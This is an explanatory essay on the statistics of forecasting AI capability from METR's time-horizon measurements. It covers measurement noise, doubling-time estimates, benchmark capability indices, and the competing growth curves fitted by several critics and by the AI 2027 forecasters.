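Unlike election forecasters, who have official vote counts, AI forecasters have to work from estimates of past results. Each point on METR's time-horizon chart comes from a statistical model and depends on the tasks METR chose and on human completion times, some of which METR had to guess. An ordinary regression through those points treats them as exact, so its standard error leaves out any error they share.

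### From task times to a doubling time

METR builds the chart in three stages, starting with an estimate of how long each task takes a skilled person. Time Horizon 1.1, the task set it introduced in early 2026, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience to attempt the tasks as quickly as possible, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the usual number of attempts at about four per task. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no usable measurements.

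In the second stage METR runs each AI model on the tasks, usually six to eight times per task, and fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other parameter, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at any other success rate p follows from the same two numbers:

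h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had time horizons of about 12 hours at 50% success and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply a shallow curve, with a β of about 0.6, that predicts 91% success on 15-minute tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks. A shallow curve makes the 50% crossing hard to locate. If the model's success rate on 12-hour tasks were 57% instead of 50%, with the same β, its 50% horizon would be 19 hours.

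In the third stage, METR uses least squares to fit a straight line to log₂ h against release date. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the earlier stages do not use release dates. The earlier fitting therefore does not contribute to the exponential growth in horizons, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that this growth occurred.

| Stage | Data | What METR estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human times | 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks | one time per task |
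| Success curves | 26 models, 6 to 8 runs per task | h and β for each model |
| Trend | about 15 frontier models in the late-2025 data | an intercept and a slope |

Data are scarcest for the longest tasks, where forecasters most need them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counted only 19 tasks estimated to take people more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and there were no tasks above 30 hours to test its upper limit. The 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which a discussion of *How to game the METR plot* cites as a sign that there is too little data. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on this task set.

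### Fewer observations than points

Running a model eight times on one task gives much less information than running it once on eight tasks, because a model mostly either can do a task or cannot. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures. If runs were independent, the fitted success rates would lead to about 60%.

Similar tasks cause the same problem, and METR accounts for it. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as 4. It calculates each interval with a bootstrap, refitting the curve many times to random resamples of the families, tasks and runs.

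The models are also related. Of the 20 models in METR's March 2026 analysis, 11 were from OpenAI, 8 from Anthropic and 1 from Google. OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex within a few months of each other and probably built them with much the same data and methods, so if one is above the trend, the others are likely to be too.

Suppose 15 models are evenly spaced in time, and the deviations of neighbouring models from the trend have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step. The true standard error of the slope is then about 1.5 times what it would be if the deviations were independent and the same size, so the 15 models give about as much information about the slope as 7 independent ones. A correlation of zero is implausible, but nobody has measured the correlation well enough to say whether 0.5 is right.

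### The free choices

Analysts can draw many different trend lines from the same runs, depending partly on which models they include. METR doesn't have the capacity to test every release, and it says on its method page that the chart should not be treated as a complete record. In spring 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without horizons. Analysts then usually keep only the models that set a record when they came out. This favors models whose measured horizon is too high by luck. The bias should grow as the measurements get noisier, which would make the recent part of the line a little too steep.

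The choice of start date matters more. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Over a year, a 210-day doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3 and a 135-day one by 6.5. Progress may really have sped up, but a short window also contains few data points. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report had already raised the possibility of a 3–5 month doubling time, based on only six data points.

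The success rate that defines a time horizon is also a choice. METR uses 50% because a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. It also reports 80% horizons, which follow a similar trend. METR (2026) cautions that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent estimate, because the same two-parameter curve produces both numbers, so the similar trend is weaker confirmation than a separate measurement would be. A model's 80% horizon can even fall when the model improves on tasks it rarely solves, because the improvement flattens the curve.

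Someone who leaves fixed success rates behind can get a very different answer. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the task length at which a model stops being more reliable than the human testers. That horizon doubles every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The algebra of two crossing curves suggests why. If the human curve has horizon H and steepness β_H, it crosses the model's curve at

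ln t = (β ln h − β_H ln H) / (β − β_H)

As h grows, ln t moves β/(β − β_H) times as fast as ln h. If the human curve is 72% as steep as the model's and both slopes stay fixed, that factor is 3.6, so the crossing would double every 1.9 months instead of every 6.8. If the human curve is 80% as steep, the crossing would double every 1.4 months. There are sensible reasons to compare models with people directly, but a forecaster who prefers this definition needs to know both slopes very well.

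Two choices remain, the tasks and the curve. (There is also the shape of the trend itself. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, found four growth curves that fit the record about equally well and disagree strongly about the future.)

### What METR found when it varied its own method

In March 2026 METR published a study of how its results depended on these choices. It had just corrected a mistake in its fitting code. A regularization term, which penalized large values of β, had made every curve slightly too flat. The penalty tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, and removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

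The study concentrated on Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon and so the fewest tasks beyond it to constrain the fit.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- |
| None (after the correction) | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Use one slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correct for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
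| Use private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, and correct for noise | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, oddly, better results on short tasks lowered the model's estimated horizon by a quarter. AI models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a steep logistic curve assigns those failures almost no probability. A single such failure makes a steep curve fit so badly that the program selects a flatter curve, which crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. Without the failures, the fitted curve can be steeper, and it crosses the line at a shorter length.

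The fall on private tasks came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five research-engineering tasks that are all public. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one that Opus 4.5 had never solved, and did far better on three others. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR thinks the scores are genuine and that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at this kind of optimisation problem. The other models' results mostly changed by 5–10%. A handful of tasks could account for almost 5 hours of horizon, which supports METR's view that task selection is its largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

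METR also tested whether the extra flexibility in its curves improved their predictions. For each combination of a model and a task family, it refitted the curve without that model's attempts at the family, then predicted them. A simpler logistic model, with one slope (β) shared by all the AI models, had the lowest error on both measures METR used. For 20 AI models, the usual method fits 40 parameters and the simpler one fits 21. The 19 extra slopes were mostly fitting noise, which is the same kind of overfitting seen in election models, though much milder. Nguyen and Fithian ran their own version of the test, and the shared slope beat METR's original method on 11 of 12 measures.

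Their own statistical models did better still because they don't assume that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For AI models, tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard as tasks that take 30 minutes. The new estimates differ most from METR's for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest AI models.

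METR was least sure about the effect of noise in the human times. It estimated that 80% of individual attempts come within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. The tasks with the longest recorded times therefore likely include many that METR overestimated, since extreme values in noisy data are often partly due to chance. METR added more noise to the data, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. It estimated that removing the noise would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40% with the usual curve. METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%, which seems fair because the method is itself an extrapolation.

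Most of these changes lowered the recent horizons, although nearly all the results stayed within METR's published intervals. Staying within an interval is a weak test when it is as wide as 5.3 to 66 hours.

### Why the slope is steadier than the points

ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the human completion times in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026. METR's method doesn't account for failed human attempts, the small number of attempts behind each average, or the guesswork in assigning times to tasks nobody completed. Carrying this uncertainty through to the final trend widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, as expected, because the people who gave up would have needed longer than those who finished. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between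 two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The logarithm explains most of this. Suppose every measured horizon is wrong by the same factor. On the chart, that adds a constant c to each point, and the line moves up or down without tilting. Only an error that grows or shrinks with the horizon changes the slope:

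measured log₂ h = c + (1 + d) × true log₂ h

The measured doubling time is then the true one divided by 1 + d, regardless of c. Because all the models attempt the same tasks, an error in the human times affects many of them together and mostly changes c.

An error in c shifts the forecast date only a little. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about 5 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Even a factor of ten is only 3.3 doublings. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about what today's models can do and still get the date of a much larger horizon roughly right.

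A long record also reduces the effect of an error in any one point. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours 35 months later, which is 7.5 doublings at 4.7 months each. With the private-task figure of 7 hours 11 minutes, it is 6.7 doublings at 5.2 months each. A 40% cut in the last point therefore lengthens the doubling time by about 11%. The same cut has a much larger effect over a short window. The published horizons for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 imply a doubling time of 1.9 months, but using the private-task figure for Opus 4.6 raises it to 4.3 months.

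The value of d could be far from zero if METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler raises and that can't be tested with the public data. Stronger people finish sooner, so the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks. Recent models' horizons would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one. If this bias understated the longest tasks' times by a factor of two relative to the shortest, the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 would contain 8.5 doublings instead of 7.5, and the doubling time would fall from 4.7 months to 4.1. METR's overestimates of the longest tasks would have the opposite effect, as its regularization mistake did.

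The choice of tasks can also change the slope, which has held up well under different treatments of the same data but less well when the data change. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the horizons of seven models on METR's original tasks and on Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. One doubling on the old tasks corresponded to 1.21 doublings on the new, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. If that ratio held across the whole record, a seven-month doubling time on the old tasks would become 5.8 months on the new ones without any change in the models. Seven models are too few to establish the ratio, and the new tasks may simply measure strong models better. Still, ErnestScribbler's variations could not have detected this effect because they all used one set of tasks.

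### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A capability index avoids relying on one set of tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They assume that each model m has a single capability C, that each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, and that

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

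where σ is the same S-shaped logistic function that METR uses. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, if other models link their tests, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met.

Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, with roughly five scores for each fitted parameter. The scale has no natural zero or unit, because adding a constant to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged, as does multiplying every C and D by a constant and dividing the slopes by it. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

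The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. To make that intelligible, Ho and colleagues converted it into METR's units:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 C − 4.58)

The conversion gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about 3 hours, compared with METR's direct estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes. The growth rate converts to a doubling time of about 4 months (the main text gives about 5), or 3.4 to 5.0 months across the interval for the growth rate. This range excludes any error in the conversion. An error of 0.1 in a model's capability changes its converted horizon by about 45%.

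The index correlated with the log horizon with an R² of 0.85. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, had a higher R² of 0.97, but Ho and colleagues warn that this may be because it shared only about 10 models with METR's data. The median R² was 0.62 among the 18 benchmarks with enough shared models to test. An analyst who wanted an impressive predictor of time horizons could have reported only FrontierMath.

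Pooling benchmarks into a single index still leaves some errors. Much of the data comes from outside sources that test models with different prompts and tools. A single number also cannot capture how developers specialise. For example, Claude models do better than the index predicts on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

Estimates of the doubling time from different measures now cover a wide range:

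| Estimate | Doubling time |
| --- | --- |
| *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 50% horizon over six years | about 7 months |
| Greenblatt, 2024 only | 6.1 months |
| Greenblatt, 2025 up to August | 4.4 months |
| Ho and colleagues, index converted to horizons | 4 to 5 months |
| *Improving Curve Fitting*, 80% horizon | 3.6 to 4.0 months |
| METR, November 2026 | 3.6 months |
| *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, human-relative horizon | 1.9 months |

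The METR figure for November comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* applied several alternative methods to 18 frontier models. Excluding the human-relative horizon, most of the spread in the estimates is associated with the period the data cover rather than the method. The estimates that use recent data mostly fall between 3.6 and 5 months.

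### How much of this is independent evidence

That agreement would be more persuasive if the estimates came from separate data. METR has also found similar exponential trends in domains outside its main task set, though the horizons differ greatly. Nathan Witkin, a critic of the METR chart, replied in a discussion at Transformer that the other benchmarks have the same weaknesses. He said that many use guessed human times, their tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train hard for all of them. Such shared errors could make every benchmark show the same trend while overstating progress in real work. Witkin has not shown that this has happened, but his argument makes the benchmarks' agreement weaker evidence than it looks, as with the election models in 2000.

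Costa audited the public evidence up to August 2026, intending to forecast AI capability from training compute. Of the 62 systems in the sample, 27 closed and 35 open-weight (meaning anyone can download the trained model), only seven had both a compute estimate and a METR horizon. None of the open-weight systems had a METR horizon. Developers of closed models increasingly keep their compute secret, and every closed 2026 release in the sample lacked an estimate. A curve through the seven systems with both measures could look smooth without showing whether compute, better algorithms or something else caused the progress.

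Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the record, or 73%, came from METR. By the measure economists use for market concentration, this is equivalent to having 1.85 equally important sources. Since 26 systems had horizons at both 50% and 80%, the 52 results are probably two numbers for each system, calculated from the same curve. Costa selected the sample, so the exact share means little. But forecasters who cite several analyses of the METR chart are mostly citing one set of measurements.

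The comparison of old and new METR tasks had the same shortage of data. Costa calculates that with seven models tested on both versions, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a change in slope only if the change is at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% change would take about 31 such models. A 10% change is as large as any ErnestScribbler found, and METR could introduce one with a new set of tasks without anyone being able to tell.

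### Whether the units mean anything

A more basic objection is that no measure of AI capability has units. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares capability with temperature. One more degree Celsius is always the same amount hotter, but one more point on a benchmark may reflect a small or very large gain in real ability. Lewis argues that benchmarks may rank models correctly without showing how much better one is than another.

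If only the order of the scores is meaningful, an analyst can stretch or compress the scale at will, turning a steady trend into an accelerating or slowing one. Costa compares six models that took both MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. When Costa expressed the scores as log-odds, the gaps between models on MMLU-Pro were 0.98 times as large as on MMLU, or almost unchanged. They were 1.31 times as large in plain percentages and 1.98 times as large, or nearly double, with logarithms.

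METR proposed human time partly to avoid such arbitrary scales. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* explains that the practical meaning of benchmark scores was unclear, and that METR wanted to express AI capabilities in terms of human ones. Human time also has a fixed unit, the hour, and *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* notes that it lets METR grade models years apart on one chart.

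Lewis's objection is strongest against claims about the speed of progress in general. It matters less to a forecaster who asks when models will succeed at month-long software tasks half the time, because that question has an answer whether or not capability has units. But the forecaster still has to assume that the step from day-long to month-long tasks resembles the steps already on the chart.

The evidence is mixed on whether the time a task takes humans predicts how difficult it is for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian found that it does across METR's software tasks as a whole. But the relationship is flat in the middle, so going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also cite METR's finding that human time hardly predicted success in video understanding, and a similar result from other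 researchers on a wide range of work tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these ability scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's improved horizon estimates did. The published horizons may therefore measure ability on METR's tasks better than they measure human time. This hardly matters for a chart of past progress, but a forecaster who extends the line to 167 hours is relying on the time measurement.

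The relationship may not continue beyond 30 hours, where METR's 2026 task set ended. Cotra, who works at METR, suspects it won't. A one-hour task is hard to divide among several people, but many month-long projects are collections of shorter tasks, so an AI system that can reliably do 80 hours of work might make progress on projects of almost any length by splitting them up. She thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a project well can itself take months. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring long tasks by how many calendar days a large team would need. This would change the chart's vertical axis and require new human completion times for every task.

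## Curves that fit the same past and predict different futures

Even with perfect measurements, a forecaster has to choose a curve before extending the time-horizon record. METR draws a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons, which assumes exponential growth. Other analysts have fitted curves that speed up and curves that level off. These curves lie close together over the years with data, but they reach month-long tasks at very different dates, and some never reach them.

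### The candidates

With H for the horizon and t for time, the main candidates are:

| Curve | Equation | Parameters | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | log₂ H = a + bt | 2 | constant doubling time |
| Quadratic | log₂ H = a + bt + ct² | 3 | superexponential if c > 0 |
| Power law | log₂ H = a + bt^c | 3 | superexponential if c > 1 |
| Shrinking doubling time | H = H₀(1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α)) | 3 | infinite at t = T₀/α |
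| S-curve | H = γσ(δ₁t + δ₂) | 3 | levels off at γ |

σ is again the logistic function. The power law applies to the logarithm of the horizon, so c = 1 gives an ordinary exponential.

Exponential growth is a special case of every other curve in the table. The quadratic reduces to it when c = 0 and the power law when c = 1. The S-curve approaches it as the ceiling γ rises, and the shrinking-doubling-time curve does so as α falls towards zero. So if an analyst fits an exponential and one of these three-parameter curves to the same data by the same criterion, the three-parameter curve will match the past at least as well, even if growth is exponential.

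### Four curves through METR's results

In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss refitted METR's results with a Bayesian version of a statistical model that educational testers use to grade exams. Each AI model has an ability and each task has a difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human takes to do the task, plus a random term, because tasks of equal length are not equally hard. Moss then tried four curves for how ability grows over time: an exponential, a quadratic, a power law, and a four-parameter S-curve that puts a ceiling on ability.

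All four fitted about equally well. The table gives the dates at which they reach a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years. (Moss chose 125 years because the AI Futures Project had linked a horizon of that length to fully automated coding.)

| Curve | One month: mean date | 95% interval | 125 years: mean date | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | Sep 2028 | Mar 2028 – May 2029 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031 – Oct 2033 |
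| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028 – Mar 2032 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 – Jan 2029 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 |
| S-curve | almost never | | almost never | |

The forecasts diverge more at longer time horizons. The exponential and the quadratic reach a one-month horizon within 10 months of each other. Getting from there to 125 years requires another 10.6 doublings, which take 46 months on the exponential and 25 on the quadratic. Their 95% intervals for reaching 125 years overlap only between June 2031 and March 2032, so a forecaster who reported just one curve would leave out most of the other's range. Moss adds that all the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact.

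Moss compared the curves by their expected log predictive density, estimated by leaving out one observation at a time. For each result, this method takes the probability that the fitted model would have given it after seeing all the other results, and adds up the logarithms:

ELPD = Σ log p(result i | all other results)

As in other leave-one-out tests, a useless parameter can lower the score. The four curves scored within about 6 points of each other. Each score is a sum over thousands of partly random results, so a gap of a few points can easily be noise, even though a 6-point gap means that the better curve gave the results as a whole a probability about 400 times higher.

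The score also tests something easier than forecasting. If each left-out observation is one AI model's result on one task, as is usual, that model's results on the other tasks still show roughly how able it is, whichever curve is used. A hindcast that left out the newest models entirely would be a harder test, but with so few models it might not distinguish between the curves either.

In the comments, a METR researcher who co-wrote the time-horizon work pointed out that METR's data go back to 2019, and guessed that the exponential and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted the curves to all the data, and the gap between them shrank to about 3 points. Including the older models also introduced a visible kink around mid-2024 that none of the smooth curves matched well. The longer record therefore made it no easier to choose between the curves,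 and the kink suggests that all four may be wrong.

The other exchange concerned the 80% horizon. Moss distinguishes the success rate on a task of average difficulty for its length from the success rate on a random task of that length, which is lower because some tasks are unusually hard. For the newest model in the data, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, the first definition gave a horizon of about 110 minutes and the second about 5, while METR's figure was 42. A statistician who works with METR agreed that the second definition was right, but the statistician's Bayesian model gave 80% horizons for recent models that were about twice METR's. Moss's estimate was probably lower because Moss had pooled measured human times with guessed ones, so errors in the guesses looked like real differences in difficulty. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured times.

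That dispute is about the level of the curve, which affects dates less than its shape does. Switching definitions delays both the one-month and the 125-year dates by 20 months with the exponential and by 10 or 11 months with the quadratic.

A standard error shows why a few years of models reveal so little about acceleration. Take n models spread evenly through T years, with log₂ horizons that scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of s. The standard error of the quadratic's c is then about

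s √(180/n) / T²

Fitting a quadratic curve to 15 models' time horizons over two years, with a scatter of half a doubling, gives a standard error of 0.43 for c, the coefficient on time squared (with horizons measured in doublings and time in years). If the doubling time starts at four months, a c of 0.43 cuts it to 2.5 months by the end of the two years, though that value is only one standard error from zero. The resulting forecast error grows roughly with the square of the distance from the middle of the data. A change of one standard error in c moves the predicted horizon by 1.6 doublings one year after the last model, and by 6.8 doublings, a factor of about 110, three years after.

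Moss also fitted a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. The fit barely changed the probability distribution Moss had assumed for that date beforehand, so the data contained practically no information about the date.

### An S-curve that had passed its midpoint

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's data support a slowdown at least as well as exponential growth. The paper fits the S-curve in the table above to the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had reported that such a fit put the inflection point, where growth starts slowing down, far in the future. Ge and colleagues found that it had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

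An S-curve's horizon at its inflection point is half its ceiling, γ, because δ₁t + δ₂ is zero there and σ(0) = ½. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of METR's original paper, gives OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, a horizon of around 110 minutes. GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes that August. A straight line between the two gives about two hours in early June, so an inflection point then would imply a ceiling of about four hours.

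Measured horizons soon exceeded the ceiling. METR had already estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, but the interval was so wide that this result alone proved little. In February 2026, the month of Ge and colleagues' preprint (dated 9 February), Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) estimated its horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, three times the ceiling, and even the lower end of the interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours, nearly seven times the ceiling.

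METR measured these later models on different tasks, which could account for part of the gap. Costa estimates that 1.21 doublings on the newer task set correspond to one on the original. With that adjustment, Opus 4.6 would exceed the curve's ceiling by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 3, so the curve's forecast would still be clearly wrong.

The exponential with a seven-month doubling time also underestimated progress. Extended from GPT-5, it gives about 4 hours for February 2026, almost exactly the S-curve's ceiling. Reaching 27 hours by November required doubling about every four months. The later measurements therefore count against both this particular S-curve and METR's original slope.

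### Why the better fit was weak evidence

Ge and colleagues measured fit by the mean squared error of the predicted horizons. The error was 27.4 for their S-curve and 339.9 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, the curves typically missed by about 5 and 18 minutes.

Ge and colleagues chose the S-curve's parameters to minimize this error, whereas METR's line minimizes squared error in the logarithm of the horizon. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so a curve that predicted zero for it would add only 16 to the sum of squares, while a 10% miss on GPT-5 adds 188. The raw error therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, even though the earlier years make up most of the record. On METR's logarithmic scale, a miss by a factor of two counts the same in 2020 as in 2025.

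In the same comparison, Ge and colleagues also fitted a more flexible exponential model, with separate exponentials for base ability and reasoning. This model reduces to METR's curve when the reasoning term is zero, so it could not have fit worse if both had been fitted by the same criterion. But its error was 2,874.7, more than eight times that of METR's curve, because they fitted it to the AI models' successes and failures instead. Differences this large can evidently come from the fitting method, so we cannot use them to decide which shape is right.

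Ge and colleagues acknowledged most of this. They wrote that the loss functions were not comparable, that they had tested their curves only in-sample, and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They said they aimed to show that existing forecasts were fragile, and they succeeded.

S-curves in general are also very hard to rule out. Far below its ceiling γ, an S-curve follows an exponential, and at horizon H it falls short of that exponential by the fraction H/γ. At a tenth of the ceiling the shortfall is 10%, which is too small to detect when the measured horizons are uncertain by a factor of two. The gap reaches a factor of two only at the inflection point. An analyst can therefore respond to each new record by raising the ceiling, and the revised curve will again fit the past.

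Ge and colleagues offered a theoretical reason to expect a plateau. They treated capability as a product of technologies, each of which follows its own S-curve:

H = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Their fit put the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. They proved that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially before the first one, then more and more slowly, and levels off after the last. On this view, past breakthroughs arrived often enough to keep the total growing exponentially, and growth will stop if breakthroughs stop. That may well be right, but the theorem takes the number of technologies as given, so a forecaster who does not know how many are still to come cannot use it to date the plateau.

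### The curve in the AI 2027 model

Other forecasters have put substantial weight on acceleration. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within about three years. It also published a model of when "superhuman coders" would arrive, meaning AI systems that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extends the trend in METR's 80% horizon until it reaches a threshold task length, which Eli Lifland set at ten years and Nikola Jurkovic at a month and a half. This version gives 45% weight to a superexponential curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

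The write-up described this curve in words. The equation comes from titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, a detailed examination by a computational physicist in June 2025. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

t = T₀ [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] / α

Solving for n and substituting it into H = H₀ × 2ⁿ gives the shrinking-doubling-time curve in the table of candidates. As n grows without limit, t approaches T₀/α, so the horizon doubles infinitely many times in a finite time. The model started from a 15-minute horizon and a 4.5-month doubling time, so with α at 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. After that, the equation gives complex numbers, and titotal found a 2030 value of −2542 − 11372i.

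The forecast depends heavily on α. Before any allowance for AI speeding up research, and counting a year as 2,000 working hours, the model's starting values give:

| α | Time to a ten-year horizon | Time to an infinite horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (exponential) | 73 months | never |
| 5% | 51 months | 90 months |
| 10% | 37 months | 45 months |
| 15% | 28 months | 30 months |
| 20% | 22 months | 22.5 months |

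The AI Futures Project set α at 10% by hand and gave it no uncertainty, though a later version added some. The project publicized the forecast with a graph whose caption said each doubling got 15% easier, and titotal found that the curve in the graph did not come from the model.

If T₀ and α stay the same, the curve reaches infinity on the same day whether the starting horizon is a nanosecond or 15 minutes. titotal also objected that the model added a speed-up from AI-assisted research to every curve, so that even its "exponential" version was superexponential.

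To test how tightly the data constrained the forecast, titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to the 11 horizons then available. One was the shrinking-doubling-time curve, with α now estimated at 8.4%, and the other was a quadratic in the logarithm. They fit the data almost equally well, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second gives a horizon of a few months.

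titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story for why some of the data should count more than the rest, and endorsed none of them:

| Story | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 curve with Jurkovic's values | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
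| Quadratic fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 10 hours | never | never |

The first two have since failed, at least for public models. A month and a half is about 250 working hours, but the longest horizon METR had reported by November 2026 was 27 hours, even at the easier 50% success rate. The other four were still possible.

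### The authors' reply

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* acknowledged several errors but disagreed that the model was bad. Fixing the problems that titotal and another critic found, along with a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median date for superhuman coders from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability that they would arrive by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. One bug that titotal found accounted for nine months of the delay.

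A 27-month correction is large for a model whose original median was 28 months away. The nine-month bug was also the main reason the model matched METR's earlier horizons poorly when extended backwards, so a test against past data could have exposed it. The authors did not run that test before publishing. After they fixed the bug, the superexponential version matched past horizons much better, which they attributed to luck.

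The forecasters liked the six stories and agreed that many curves fit the past. But they had based the superexponential curve mainly on conceptual arguments, and considered the data weak evidence either way. On reflection, they thought they should have given that curve more than 45% weight.

They replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because how easy a doubling is depends on how capable the models already are. Moving the start from 15 minutes to one millisecond adds 19.8 doublings. If α is 10% and the doubling time at 15 minutes is 5 months, the first of those doublings should take about 40 months. This resolves the nanosecond paradox, but the date still depends just as much on T₀ and α.

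Lifland also checked α against his own experience of programming. Without looking at what his answers implied for α, he estimated how hard it is to go from one-week to four-week tasks compared with going from one hour to four hours. His estimates implied that each doubling takes about 7% less effort than the last. The same exercise for weeks to years implied 30%. He concluded that the curve was probably too aggressive at short horizons and not aggressive enough at long ones, but he had found no better curve that was equally simple. Estimating blind was a sensible precaution, but the range from 7% to 30% covers nearly every forecast in the α table.

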